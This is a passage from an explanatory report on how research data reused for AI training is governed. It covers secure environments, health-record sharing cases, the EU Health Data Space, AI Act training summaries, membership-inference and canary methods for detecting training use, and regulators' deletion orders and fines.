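5. Staff check each file there and release it if it reveals nothing about an individual.

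Under the dementia university's rules, a table of average memory scores for groups of 400 people would pass, but a table by age and village might not, because a village may have only one volunteer over 90. Checkers commonly refuse any figure based on fewer than a set number of people.

Some systems let researchers analyse records without seeing them. OpenSAFELY, which British researchers built in 2020 to study Covid-19, gives users made-up records for writing and testing their programs. It then runs the programs on the real records, and users see only the checked results.

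The EDPB lists secure environments among its safeguards for research and recommends particularly strict limits on what genetic and biometric data may be used for. If a recipient's research does not require identifiable data, the EDPB wants the provider to anonymise the data before sending it.

### Four collections of health records

Health records show how well such controls work, because hospitals and research bodies have shared them under very different arrangements.

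| | Stated purpose | Who had access | What they made | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free and DeepMind, from 2015 | direct care of patients | DeepMind, as the hospital's contractor | an app that warns of kidney injury | nothing at the outset; the ICO found a breach in 2017 |
| Foresight, 2025 | Covid-19 research | university researchers, inside an NHS environment | a model that predicts health events | NHS England paused it after doctors complained |
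| UK Biobank, since 2012 | health research in the public interest | approved universities and companies | thousands of studies, and commercial products | mainly its own access rules |
| IQVIA in Italy, to 2026 | research in family medicine, and studies for clients | IQVIA, which ran the database | reports for drug companies | doctors stopped sending data in 2023; a fine followed in 2026 |

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company, records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test Streams, an app that told doctors when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury. The parties treated this as direct care, for which British hospitals may assume that patients agree to sharing. But most of these patients had no kidney problem, and testing software is not treatment. The ICO concluded that patients would not have expected this use of their records and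 that the trust had told them too little about it.

DeepMind used an existing NHS formula in Streams and did not train a model on the records, although the case is often described as an AI story. The contract barred DeepMind from using the data for other purposes. The failure was in the trust's own decision about purpose, which nobody outside the two organisations had reviewed. The journalist Hal Hodson revealed the extent of the sharing in *New Scientist* in 2016.

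Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight on coded records of about 57 million people in England. It works like a language model but predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word. The records included data that family doctors had supplied to NHS England for pandemic planning and research, and the project had approval as Covid-19 research.

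After the researchers announced the model in May 2025, representatives of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told them about this use, and NHS England paused the work. The researchers could answer that the approved project concerned Covid-19 and that no data had left the environment. The doctors' objection is still serious, because a model that can predict a thousand diseases is useful far beyond that project, and approving the project's purpose did not mean approving everything the model could do.

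The pause was effective because the records and the weights were both on NHS England's system, so it could halt the project by withdrawing access. Meta could not do this with LLaMA.

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data, scans and genetic sequences from about 500,000 volunteers, who agreed to health research in the public interest. Companies may apply for access on much the same terms as universities, and sign a contract not to identify anyone or pass the data on. Drug companies have also paid for genetic sequencing in return for exclusive access to the results for a limited period before other approved researchers could use them.

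In November 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given data to several firms that serve insurers, including Lydia.ai, a Canadian company that sells AI health scores. In the project's early years UK Biobank had told the public that insurers would not get even anonymised data, but it removed the statement before its main recruitment began. It defended the approvals as health research on data without names. The consent form arguably allowed this use, but a volunteer who remembered the earlier assurance would have reason to feel misled. UK Biobank had a working process for approving access, and critics disputed how it interpreted "health research in the public interest".

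A different weakness appeared in April 2026, when the British government told Parliament that sellers had offered UK Biobank data on Alibaba's Chinese marketplaces. UK Biobank traced the data to research institutions that had obtained it legitimately, and suspended their access. By then it had moved most work to an online platform, but for years it had let approved researchers download the files. A contract could not protect those copies, just as Meta's licence could not protect the LLaMA weights.

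The Italian database belonged to a subsidiary of IQVIA, an American company that analyses health data for drug makers. About 800 family doctors kept their patient files in the same software, and an add-on copied the records of about one million patients from it. According to Rijo (2026), *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, IQVIA paid for the software, and in return the doctors agreed to supply data for statistical, epidemiological and market research.

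The project also had research aims, such as training doctors to record their work in a standard form and building a reference database for primary care. A scientific society of family doctors received an extract every six months. IQVIA kept a second version for its own business and used it for studies that drug companies commissioned.

IQVIA maintained that the data was anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. The Italian authority, the Garante, rejected this claim in its *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026* (Garante Privacy, 2026), decision no. 710. Each patient had kept the same code for years. According to the EDPB's summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the code linked diagnoses, prescriptions and test results to the patient's sex, year of birth and location, which was enough to single people out.

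Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that the company relied on two risk assessments, which rated the risk low using k-anonymity, a measure of how many people share the same combination of traits. The Garante replied that this measure covers only some of the traits. It also rejected the argument, based on *EDPS v SRB*, that IQVIA was a mere recipient that could not identify anyone, because IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid for it and owned the database. The data were also not anonymous because the free-text notes contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients.

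The Garante fined IQVIA €7 million. The EDPB's summary lists a missing legal basis, inadequate information for patients and weak security. It includes no finding that the drug companies' studies were incompatible with the original purpose, and the Garante did not need one to impose the fine. To continue, IQVIA must comply within 120 days, or the doctors must anonymise the records themselves before sending them, much as the EDPB's research draft recommends. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

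Prior authorisation does not guarantee compliance either. CNIL had approved two health databases run by IQVIA's French subsidiary, on conditions meant to protect patients. In May 2026 it fined the subsidiary €5 million, partly for breaching those conditions (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). Inspectors first visited in 2021, after a broadcast investigation (PPC Land, *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5M for health data warehouse breaches*, 2026). In both countries, the company that ran the database also earned money from using it, and a secure system does little to keep data to its permitted purpose under that arrangement.

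### Whether weights may leave

Foresight's weights stayed inside the environment, but a company that trains a model there will want to sell it elsewhere. Staff who check results are used to tables and charts, and they can read 200 figures in a table. They can't check a model the size of the dementia model this way, because it has 100 million weights and no single weight means anything by itself.

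A researcher could deliberately hide records in a model's weights. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in 2017 that altered training software can produce a model that performs normally but contains recoverable training data. An honest researcher may include records by accident, because models can memorise their training data. Weights therefore cannot count as an ordinary research result just because the researcher calls them one.

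GRAIMATTER, a British research project, published recommendations in 2022 on releasing trained models from secure research environments. Staff can attack a model before release, for example with membership inference, and refuse to export it if an attack succeeds. They can also keep the model inside the environment and let outsiders send it queries. Neither solution is complete, because attacks can miss weaknesses and hosting a model costs money for as long as anyone uses it.

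The score estimator would probably pass the tests, so its weights could leave the environment. As in branch B, the university would then have an anonymous model, and a call-centre company could download it if the university published it. An environment can prevent the recordings from being used for a different purpose, but it cannot restrict how an exported model is used. To control the model's use, the university would have to bind each recipient by contract or keep the model on its own servers.

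### The European Health Data Space

The EU will make controlled access the standard route to health records. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, obliges hospitals, research bodies and many companies to make health data available for reuse. Each member state must set up a health data access body that decides on applications. Article 53 lists the purposes for which it may grant a permit:

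- public health and occupational health, such as surveillance of epidemics;
- policymaking and regulation in the health sector;
- official statistics;
- teaching in health and care;
- scientific research related to health or care;
- better treatment for patients, based on data about others.

The first three purposes are reserved for public bodies. Research expressly includes developing products and services, and training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, provided the aim is to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use the results. The regulation thus allows a commercial developer working on health to train on patients' records without their consent, whereas the GDPR leaves that question to the compatibility test.

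Article 54 prohibits using the data for advertising, discrimination by insurers, decisions that harm people, less favourable job offers or credit terms, or the development of harmful products such as tobacco or addictive services.

Users must work in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data. They must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and the access body can revoke a permit if they break its terms. Patients may opt out of reuse, though member states can make exceptions for important public purposes.

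The call-centre company would not get a permit, because rating sales calls is not health research. A company that wanted to turn the dementia study into a test for family doctors could get one, although a rule restricting models to research would have prevented this. An insurer would be refused a permit if it stated its purpose honestly.

The harder case is a developer that trains a diagnostic model with a permit, exports the weights as anonymous and sells the model to an insurer. The regulation's definition of electronic health data includes anonymised data, so an authority could argue that the prohibitions still apply. But it is not obvious that weights are health data at all, and the regulation does not settle the question.

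The rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029. Some types of data follow on 26 March 2031, including genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts such as the dementia volunteers. Until then, access to health records depends on national law and on contracts like UK Biobank's.

### What controlled access can enforce, and at what price

Under the general rule, the call-centre company judges for itself whether its purpose is compatible with dementia research, and an authority may review that judgement years later if it learns of the training. Under controlled access, an access body decides before the company can use the data. It can refuse, it logs what each user does, and it can cut off a user whose plans change.

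That last power matters in joint projects. In one of the EDPB's examples, hospitals and a drug company study lymphoma patients together, and the company later starts developing its own drug for the side effects of treatment. The company alone is responsible for that new use. If it had a copy of the data, its own lawyers might be the only people to consider whether the new purpose was allowed. If it could use the data only in a secure environment, it would have to apply again.

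Controlled access also works without settling whether the data is anonymous. The university can refuse the company access to data that no longer counts as personal, which a regulator could not do under the GDPR. Its weakness is that the protection depends entirely on whoever grants access, as the Royal Free and IQVIA cases show. Participants or an outside committee should therefore have a say in approvals, and the EDPB suggests oversight bodies that include participants.

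Controlled access makes science less open. Anyone can check a study whose data is on a public website, whether they are a student with no grant, a journalist, or a critic the university would rather not help. When the data is held in a secure environment, a critic needs approval from the institution whose work is in question. The European access bodies will have three months to decide on a complete application, and may take longer in complex cases. Users pay fees, and researchers outside the EU may find it harder to get in. Training a large model also needs computing power that few environments have. Foresight's researchers relied on help from Amazon and the software company Databricks.

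Peng and colleagues' audit showed how much face recognition research depended on datasets that anyone could copy. Some of that research examined bias in commercial products. Strict access controls would have kept several companies from obtaining the photographs, but they would probably also have excluded some of those companies' critics.

For the dementia recordings, controlled access is worth its drawbacks. The consent form promised that other researchers could check and extend the work. They could do that by using the recordings in a secure environment, while the code and made-up sample recordings were available to everyone. The volunteers would lose little, and the call-centre company would have to get recordings of elderly speakers elsewhere. The case for controlled access is weaker for data that reveals little about anyone, such as the dialect institute's spellings, because the restrictions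 would mostly keep out researchers.

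## Whether anyone can discover the breach

A secure environment logs who used the data and for what. The university put its dementia recordings on an open website, where the server can record a download but not the reason for it. In branch A, outsiders cannot see the training that follows. A volunteer who wonders whether her voice went into the product, or a regulator who suspects it did, can test the model or look for the documents that the law requires the company to write.

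### Notices, records and impact assessments

Article 14 of the GDPR requires the company to notify the volunteers within a month at most. The article makes an exception when notifying people would take disproportionate effort, particularly for scientific research, so a company that calls its training research can more easily justify posting a notice on its website instead of writing to anyone. Under Recital 61, a controller may also give only general information about its sources if it has combined so many that it cannot name the origin of a particular record.

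A website notice helps only the volunteers who read it. The EDPB acknowledges in its scraping draft that people often do not know that somebody is scraping their data. The draft leaves out brokers who scrape only to supply others, so it does not discuss the duties of some companies that a dataset can pass through.

A volunteer can also ask a company whether it processes data about her. Under Article 15, the company must tell her and give any information it has about the source of the data. But she would have to guess which company to ask. The company has no names, so it could reply that it cannot tell which recording is hers. She could then help it find the recording, presumably by sending a sample of her voice.

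Article 30 requires controllers to keep a record of their processing and show it to the authority on request. The record must cover purposes, categories of people and data, recipients, and, where possible, deletion dates, but it does not have to name the source of the data. The company could truthfully write "voice recordings of adults, for developing speech recognition", and an inspector would learn nothing about dementia research unless the company also declared that it held health data.

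A data protection impact assessment would contain more information. The company must write one before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which includes using health data on a large scale. The company does not have to publish the assessment, and must consult the authority only if it concludes that a high risk remains despite its safeguards.

The authority can demand all these documents, question the company and inspect its equipment. The company would then have to name the university's website or lie to the regulator. But the authority needs a reason to choose this company from the thousands that train models. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator, which leads the supervision of many large technology companies, reviews their AI products before launch. These reviews increased significantly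 between 2021 and 2025, but they are voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, so they are a poor way to find a company that is hiding a breach.

### The AI Act's summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of this summary and lists helping people exercise their data protection rights among its aims.

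The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they may leave gaps where the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, if they declare and justify those gaps.

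The call-centre company probably has no such duty, because software that transcribes and rates calls is not a general-purpose model. The summary would matter if the developer of a large speech or language model had trained on the recordings. The details requested in the template depend on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | name and link for each large one; a general description of the others |
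| Data licensed from rightsholders | whether it has such licences, and for what kind of content |
| Other private datasets | names only if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites it scraped | crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) |
| Output of other AI models | names of general-purpose models on the market; information about any others |

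A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as audio or images, that went into the model. The dementia recordings come to about 3,300 hours, so the developer would have to name them only if its public audio datasets totalled less than about 110,000 hours. MS-Celeb-1M has ten million pictures, so the developer would have to name it only if its public image datasets totalled less than about 330 million images. The threshold therefore tends to leave out small, specialised collections, which include most research datasets.

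The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work or record was in the training data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given website. This would not help a volunteer whose recording the developer got by downloading a dataset.

### What the published summaries reveal

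*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept counting in an online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. In December 2026 the tracker listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

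Providers have published more summaries, but with little more detail. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but did not specify which of its dated releases. None of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries.

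OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of the summaries large developers publish. Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. It mentions "speech or audiovisual datasets" among the smaller ones, but not whether these include recordings from a medical study. It confirms that OpenAI used private datasets from third parties but names none. OpenAI also reports more than a million hours of audio in total. If even an eighth of that came from public datasets, the dementia recordings would be too small to name.

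The summary for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, shows that a developer can disclose much more. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 18 large datasets with their licences, six each for text, audio and images, and links to a full list of the smaller ones. The dementia recordings would appear there if the institute had used them.

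Even so, the Apertus summary does not show whether the data was used in line with its original purpose. The institute excluded datasets whose licences prohibit commercial use. One of the image datasets it kept is a selection of 12 million pictures from LAION, under a permissive licence. The licence sets out what the person who compiled the selection allows, but not why the people in the pictures put them online. A reader who knows the dataset's name can at least investigate its history.

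Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels on food and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The GPT-6 Astra summary supports their argument, because nearly every field is filled in but it contains nothing a volunteer could act on.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published a summary. The questions concerned copyright, so data protection authorities would have to ask their own. The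 AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

### How a membership test works

Membership inference might provide evidence without the developer's help. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the technique in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tested it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records.

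Models usually perform better on examples they were trained on, and the test uses this difference. An investigator gives the model a recording and calculates a score, such as how accurately the model predicts the right answer. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the investigator concludes that the recording was in the training set.

The starting assumption (the null hypothesis) is that the model never trained on the recording, and a high score is evidence against it. The test is judged by its true positive rate, the share of training records it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of other records it flags by mistake. Raising the score threshold for flagging a record lowers both rates.

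Suppose a test flags 30% of training records and wrongly flags 1% of other records. If an investigator tests 10,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training set, the test correctly flags 300 of those and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. A positive result is therefore right in 300 of 390 cases, or about 77%. That percentage would be very different if training records were much more or less common among those tested.

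| Share of tested records that were in the training set | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,500 | 50 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 300 | 90 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 3% |

A regulator that tested products at random would be near the bottom of the table, and most of its positive results would be wrong, whereas one acting on a tip from an employee would be near the top. The test is therefore much better for confirming a suspicion than for finding breaches that no one suspected.

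Testing a whole dataset is more powerful. The test should flag about 100 of the 10,000 recordings, give or take 20, if the call-centre company had used none of them, about 390 if it had used 1,000, and about 3,000 if it had used them all. A much weaker test, which caught 2% of training records instead of 30%, would still flag 200 if the company had used the full dataset, far more than chance would explain.

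Pooling records in this way is also a response to the growth of models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data and go through it fewer times, so each record leaves a fainter trace.

### Results on large models

Researchers usually summarise these tests with AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training set. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

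*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. It used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data, so the results could be checked. The study matched training texts with other texts in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, also among the simplest, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink it. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than web pages or scientific papers.

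Matching the texts matters because a test can seem to work for the wrong reason. Several earlier benchmarks compared old Wikipedia articles, which the model had seen, with articles written after its training, so a test could do well by recognising recent topics. When Shi and colleagues deliberately used texts that did not match, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

The tests in OLMo-Detect take fairly little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether a method that uses more would do better. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion weights each, on different random halves of a collection of web text. For any text, they could then compare the behavior of models that had seen it with that of models that had not. The method clearly beat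 guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models had gone through their data once, as is common for large language models.

Repeating the training data helped. When Hayes and colleagues trained one design twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The dementia model trained on its 10,000 recordings many times, so a test should work better on it than on a chatbot. A test should also work better on the call-centre company's model if the company trained on the recordings alone, but the advantage should be much smaller if it mixed them with a million hours of other speech.

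### Why a positive test is not proof

All the calculations above assume that the investigator knows the false positive rate. If the test flagged 5% of recordings of elderly, hesitant speakers that were not used in training, it would flag 500 of the 10,000 recordings even if the company had trained on none of them. An investigator who believed the rate was 1% would conclude that the company had trained on about 1,400.

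*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false positive rate of these attacks on a large commercial model, meaning how often they flag data the model was not trained on. Measuring that rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the disputed data. Outsiders do not know what else was in the training set, and cannot afford to retrain the model without the disputed data.

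*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that membership tests also often flag records that merely resemble a training record. In the paper's hypothetical case, an auditor uses a membership test in court, and the company discredits the auditor by showing that the same test flags similar records it never used. A volunteer who had also taken part in a different speech study might cause the same confusion, because the model could have learned her voice from those recordings.

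The company is in a good position to dispute a test result because it alone knows the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies such disputes from the owner's side and assumes that both the model and its dataset are proprietary. But under the GDPR the company must be able to demonstrate compliance. A regulator with a suspicious test result could ask for the training files, and the company could not respond only by criticising the statistics. A volunteer who sued could not demand the files as easily. The test therefore gives an authority a reason to open an inquiry, even if it would be weak evidence in court.

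### Planted and withheld records

Zhang and colleagues name three methods that could provide sound proof: planting records (which they call canaries) in the training data, watermarking it, and extracting it from the model. The first two work because the dataset's publisher creates the baseline in advance.

To plant a record, the university could invent 1,000 nonsense surnames, choose one at random, and have an actor say it in a few recordings before publishing them. Years later, an investigator would check which surname a suspect transcription model assigns the highest probability. If the published surname ranks first, either somebody trained the model on the recordings or this is a 1-in-1,000 coincidence. The investigator doesn't need to know what else was in the training set, because the other 999 surnames provide a baseline for chance. A watermark spreads a similar signal over many real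 records by making small changes to them.

Planted records cause problems for research. Other scientists would need to know which recordings are false, and the company could use the same list to remove them. The company might also remove them by accident when it filters its data. A single nonsense name might have too little effect on the model to make it more likely to produce that name, since models mostly memorise what is repeated in their training data.

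The university could avoid using false data by choosing 500 of its real recordings at random and never publishing them. Because the choice was random, the withheld recordings would show how often a membership test flags recordings that the company's model was not trained on. If the test flagged 1% of the withheld recordings and 30% of the published ones, the company would struggle to explain the difference. Researchers could still study the withheld recordings in a secure environment.

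All of these precautions have to be in place before the data goes online, so they come too late for MS-Celeb-1M, LAION-5B and the other collections that companies have already copied. The methods also differ in how much they require of the developer.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple membership test | the suspect records, and similar ones the model never saw | the model's scores for chosen inputs |
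| Test with reference models | the same, and the means to train many similar models | scores, and details of design and training |
| Withheld recordings | a random sample that never left the university | scores |
| Planted records | invented records published with the dataset | scores, or sometimes only ordinary output |
| Extraction | prompts or recordings that bring out training data | ordinary access to the product |
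| Comparison of weights (branch B) | the university's weights | the product's weights |

Commercial products seldom reveal scores, and the call-centre software returns only transcripts and ratings. An authority with the power to order the company to supply the scores could also order it to hand over the training files. Volunteers and journalists would benefit most from a test but lack that power, so they are usually limited to trying to extract training data from the model.

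### Models built from other models

Tracing the data becomes harder when the company does not use it directly. In branch B an investigator could at least compare two sets of weights. Documents help less, because most developers who share models on Hugging Face do not name their training data. Under the AI Act, a developer that modifies another general-purpose model must name that model, but has to summarise only the data it added. A reader must then look for the original model's summary, which may not exist before August 2027.

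The company could also learn from the university's model through distillation. It might have the dementia model score thousands of its own customers' calls, and then train a new model on those calls and scores. The new model would share no weights with the university's and would never have processed a volunteer's recording. Most of the methods in the table would find little, even though the volunteers' data had shaped the product.

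The AI Act's template for general-purpose models covers distillation. OpenAI states that it generated training data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as well as unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and as of December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol or Terra. For the unnamed models, OpenAI gives only a sentence about what kind of data they produce. The template calls for a general description of such models' own training data only if the developer knows it and people may need it to exercise their rights.

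A breach becomes harder to detect from outside with each step in the chain of developers, and no technical method in the table can reliably trace research data through two rounds of distillation. Plain documentation by each developer would solve most of this problem.

### Which routes have exposed the most

Published papers have revealed more than any other source, because company scientists name the datasets they use, but they rarely cover products.

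Journalism comes next. Reporters brought the face datasets and the Royal Free and UK Biobank cases to public attention, and prompted regulators to act, as with IQVIA in France. Regulators have discovered important facts themselves, such as the direct identifiers in IQVIA's Italian database, but usually once they knew where to look.

Lawsuits have exposed fewer cases but in more depth, such as the Microsoft contractor's use of the Diversity in Faces dataset. GEMA's case against OpenAI is the best example of using text extracted from a model as evidence, which worked because famous lyrics are easy to recognise.

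Leaks have mostly exposed stray copies, such as the UK Biobank data on Alibaba's marketplaces and the LLaMA weights on 4chan. These copies showed that controls had failed, but not whether anyone had built a product with them. An employee who reported a training source to the AI Office or a data protection authority could provide much better evidence.

The notices, records and summaries that the law requires have so far done little to help anyone discover breaches. The AI Act's summaries may improve now that the AI Office is asking questions. Membership tests and planted records have helped least, since neither exposed any of the cases described here.

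The call-centre company publishes no research and does not have to publish a summary, and its product does not reproduce its training data. Unless a regulator happens to inspect the company, the most likely way for the volunteers to find out is from an employee.

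## What an authority can order, and what happened when one did

If an employee reports the call-centre company and the supervisory authority finds the dementia recordings among the company's training files, the authority can use the corrective powers listed in Article 58(2) of the GDPR. The list starts with a warning, but the powers that matter most for a trained model are four kinds of order.

1. The authority can fine the company. For a breach of a basic principle such as purpose limitation, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
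2. It can ban the processing, temporarily or for good. The company would have to stop training on the recordings, and to stop running the software if the weights contained the volunteers' data.
3. It can order the company to erase personal data, which clearly covers the recordings.
4. It can order the company to delete the model.

The GDPR does not mention models, so the fourth power is a matter of interpretation, which the EDPB set out in its 2024 opinion. If a developer cannot erase only the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The authority may also consider whether the developer could fix the breach with a milder measure, such as retraining. An authority probably cannot order the erasure of an anonymous model, because the GDPR does not apply to it.

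### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known model deletion order came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters for political campaigns. *Opinion of the Commission*, by Commissioner Noah Phillips, traces the affair to researchers at the University of Cambridge, who had found that the public Facebook pages a person "likes" could predict that person's personality. In early 2014 Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate, SCL Elections, looked for an academic to help commercialise the finding.

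It found Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer who ran a psychology laboratory at the university. The laboratory already had a registered Facebook app, which was valuable because Facebook was about to stop new apps from collecting data on their users' friends but gave existing apps another year. Kogan founded a company, signed a contract with SCL Elections and converted the app for the project. Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections revised the app's terms of use, added survey questions and paid all the costs, more than $500,000.

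Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans took the survey for a few dollars each. Half of them at first refused to let the app see their Facebook data, so the project added an assurance that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information". The app then collected their Facebook user IDs, which link to their profiles. Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' answers and likes, and used it to assign personality scores to their friends, who had not taken the survey. The app took data from 50 to 65 million friends.

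The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, that came from it "in whole or in part". The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data and confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. On paper, this is about as far as a deletion order can go, because the wording covers even a later model derived partly from one trained on the data.

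The order had little practical effect. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint. Phillips noted that other people or firms still had the data, or models based on it, although Kogan and SCL Elections had certified to Facebook that they had deleted theirs. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted similar orders. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier settlement with the FTC.

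The FTC charged Cambridge Analytica only with deception. Two of the three charges concerned false claims about a transatlantic privacy scheme, and the third concerned the promise not to collect identifiable information. If the app had disclosed that it collected user IDs, the third charge would have failed, even though a research app had become a tool for political marketing. European purpose limitation would have supported a different complaint, that nobody told the participants what the purpose was. The data did not change purpose after collection, because the commercial contract came before the survey.

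### Everalbum and OkCupid

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In a complaint announced in January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had promised to apply face recognition only if users switched it on, but had activated it automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The final settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads.

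By then the app had shut down, and the face recognition business was selling to corporate customers as Paravision, the Harvard JOLT Digest reported. Paravision said that its current model, released in September 2020, used no photos from Ever. If so, the order required the company to destroy models it had already replaced. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that Paravision also settled a class action under the Illinois biometric privacy law in February 2021.

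The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* describes a 2026 case in which the FTC acted against OkCupid, a dating site that had given user data to the face recognition firm Clarifai. Clarifai asked for the data in 2014. OkCupid, whose founders were investors in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, without a formal agreement or any limit on their use. The FTC alleged that the transfer broke OkCupid's own privacy policy.

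The settlement of March 2026 prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group from misrepresenting how they handle data. It includes no fine, because the FTC cannot impose one for a first offence of this kind, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, but Clarifai certified to the agency in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. This may be the most complete removal in any of these cases, but it came 12 years after the transfer, and Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models.

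The OkCupid settlement also shows a limit of deception law for research data. The FTC could act because OkCupid had broken a promise to its users. The call-centre company has never promised the dementia volunteers anything, so the FTC would not have that basis for acting against it.

### Scatter Lab and Alipay

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission came closer to enforcing purpose limitation in April 2021. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, offered apps that analysed users' messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main chat service, for signs of affection. It used some 9.4 billion of these messages, from about 600,000 people, to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The apps' privacy policies mentioned developing new services. The commission held that this was too vague for users to expect a chatbot, and that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the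 purpose for which it collected them. The company had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses before training.

The commission also objected to 1,431 sentences that Scatter Lab had published on GitHub, with first names and places still in them. This release moved private data from a commercial service into an open resource for other developers, the opposite direction from the dementia recordings.

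The fines came to 103.3 million won, about $93,000. Scatter Lab had already withdrawn the chatbot in January 2021 and promised to destroy its database and model. It launched a new version in 2022. The company went without its product for well over a year, which probably hurt it more than the fines did.

In January 2025 the commission ordered Alipay, the Chinese payment company, to destroy a model that scored how likely Apple's Korean customers were to have too little money in their accounts for purchases. Alipay's Singapore branch calculated the scores for Apple using data on about 40 million people, which the Korean service Kakao Pay had supplied without their consent. Some of them had never linked Kakao Pay to Apple. The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won and Apple about 2.4 billion.

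Alipay's model was much easier to deal with than a chatbot. It had one narrow function and was built largely on data from a single unlawful source, so destroying it would do little harm to other customers. But the model was on Alipay's systems outside Korea, so the commission would depend heavily on Alipay to confirm the destruction.

### X and OpenAI

European authorities have relied more on bans and fines than on orders against models. In summer 2024, X, formerly Twitter, was training its chatbot Grok on the public posts of European users. The Irish authority used an emergency power to ask the High Court in Dublin for a suspension. Within days, X agreed to stop using the posts of EU users that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September, X made the undertaking permanent, and the authority ended the proceedings.

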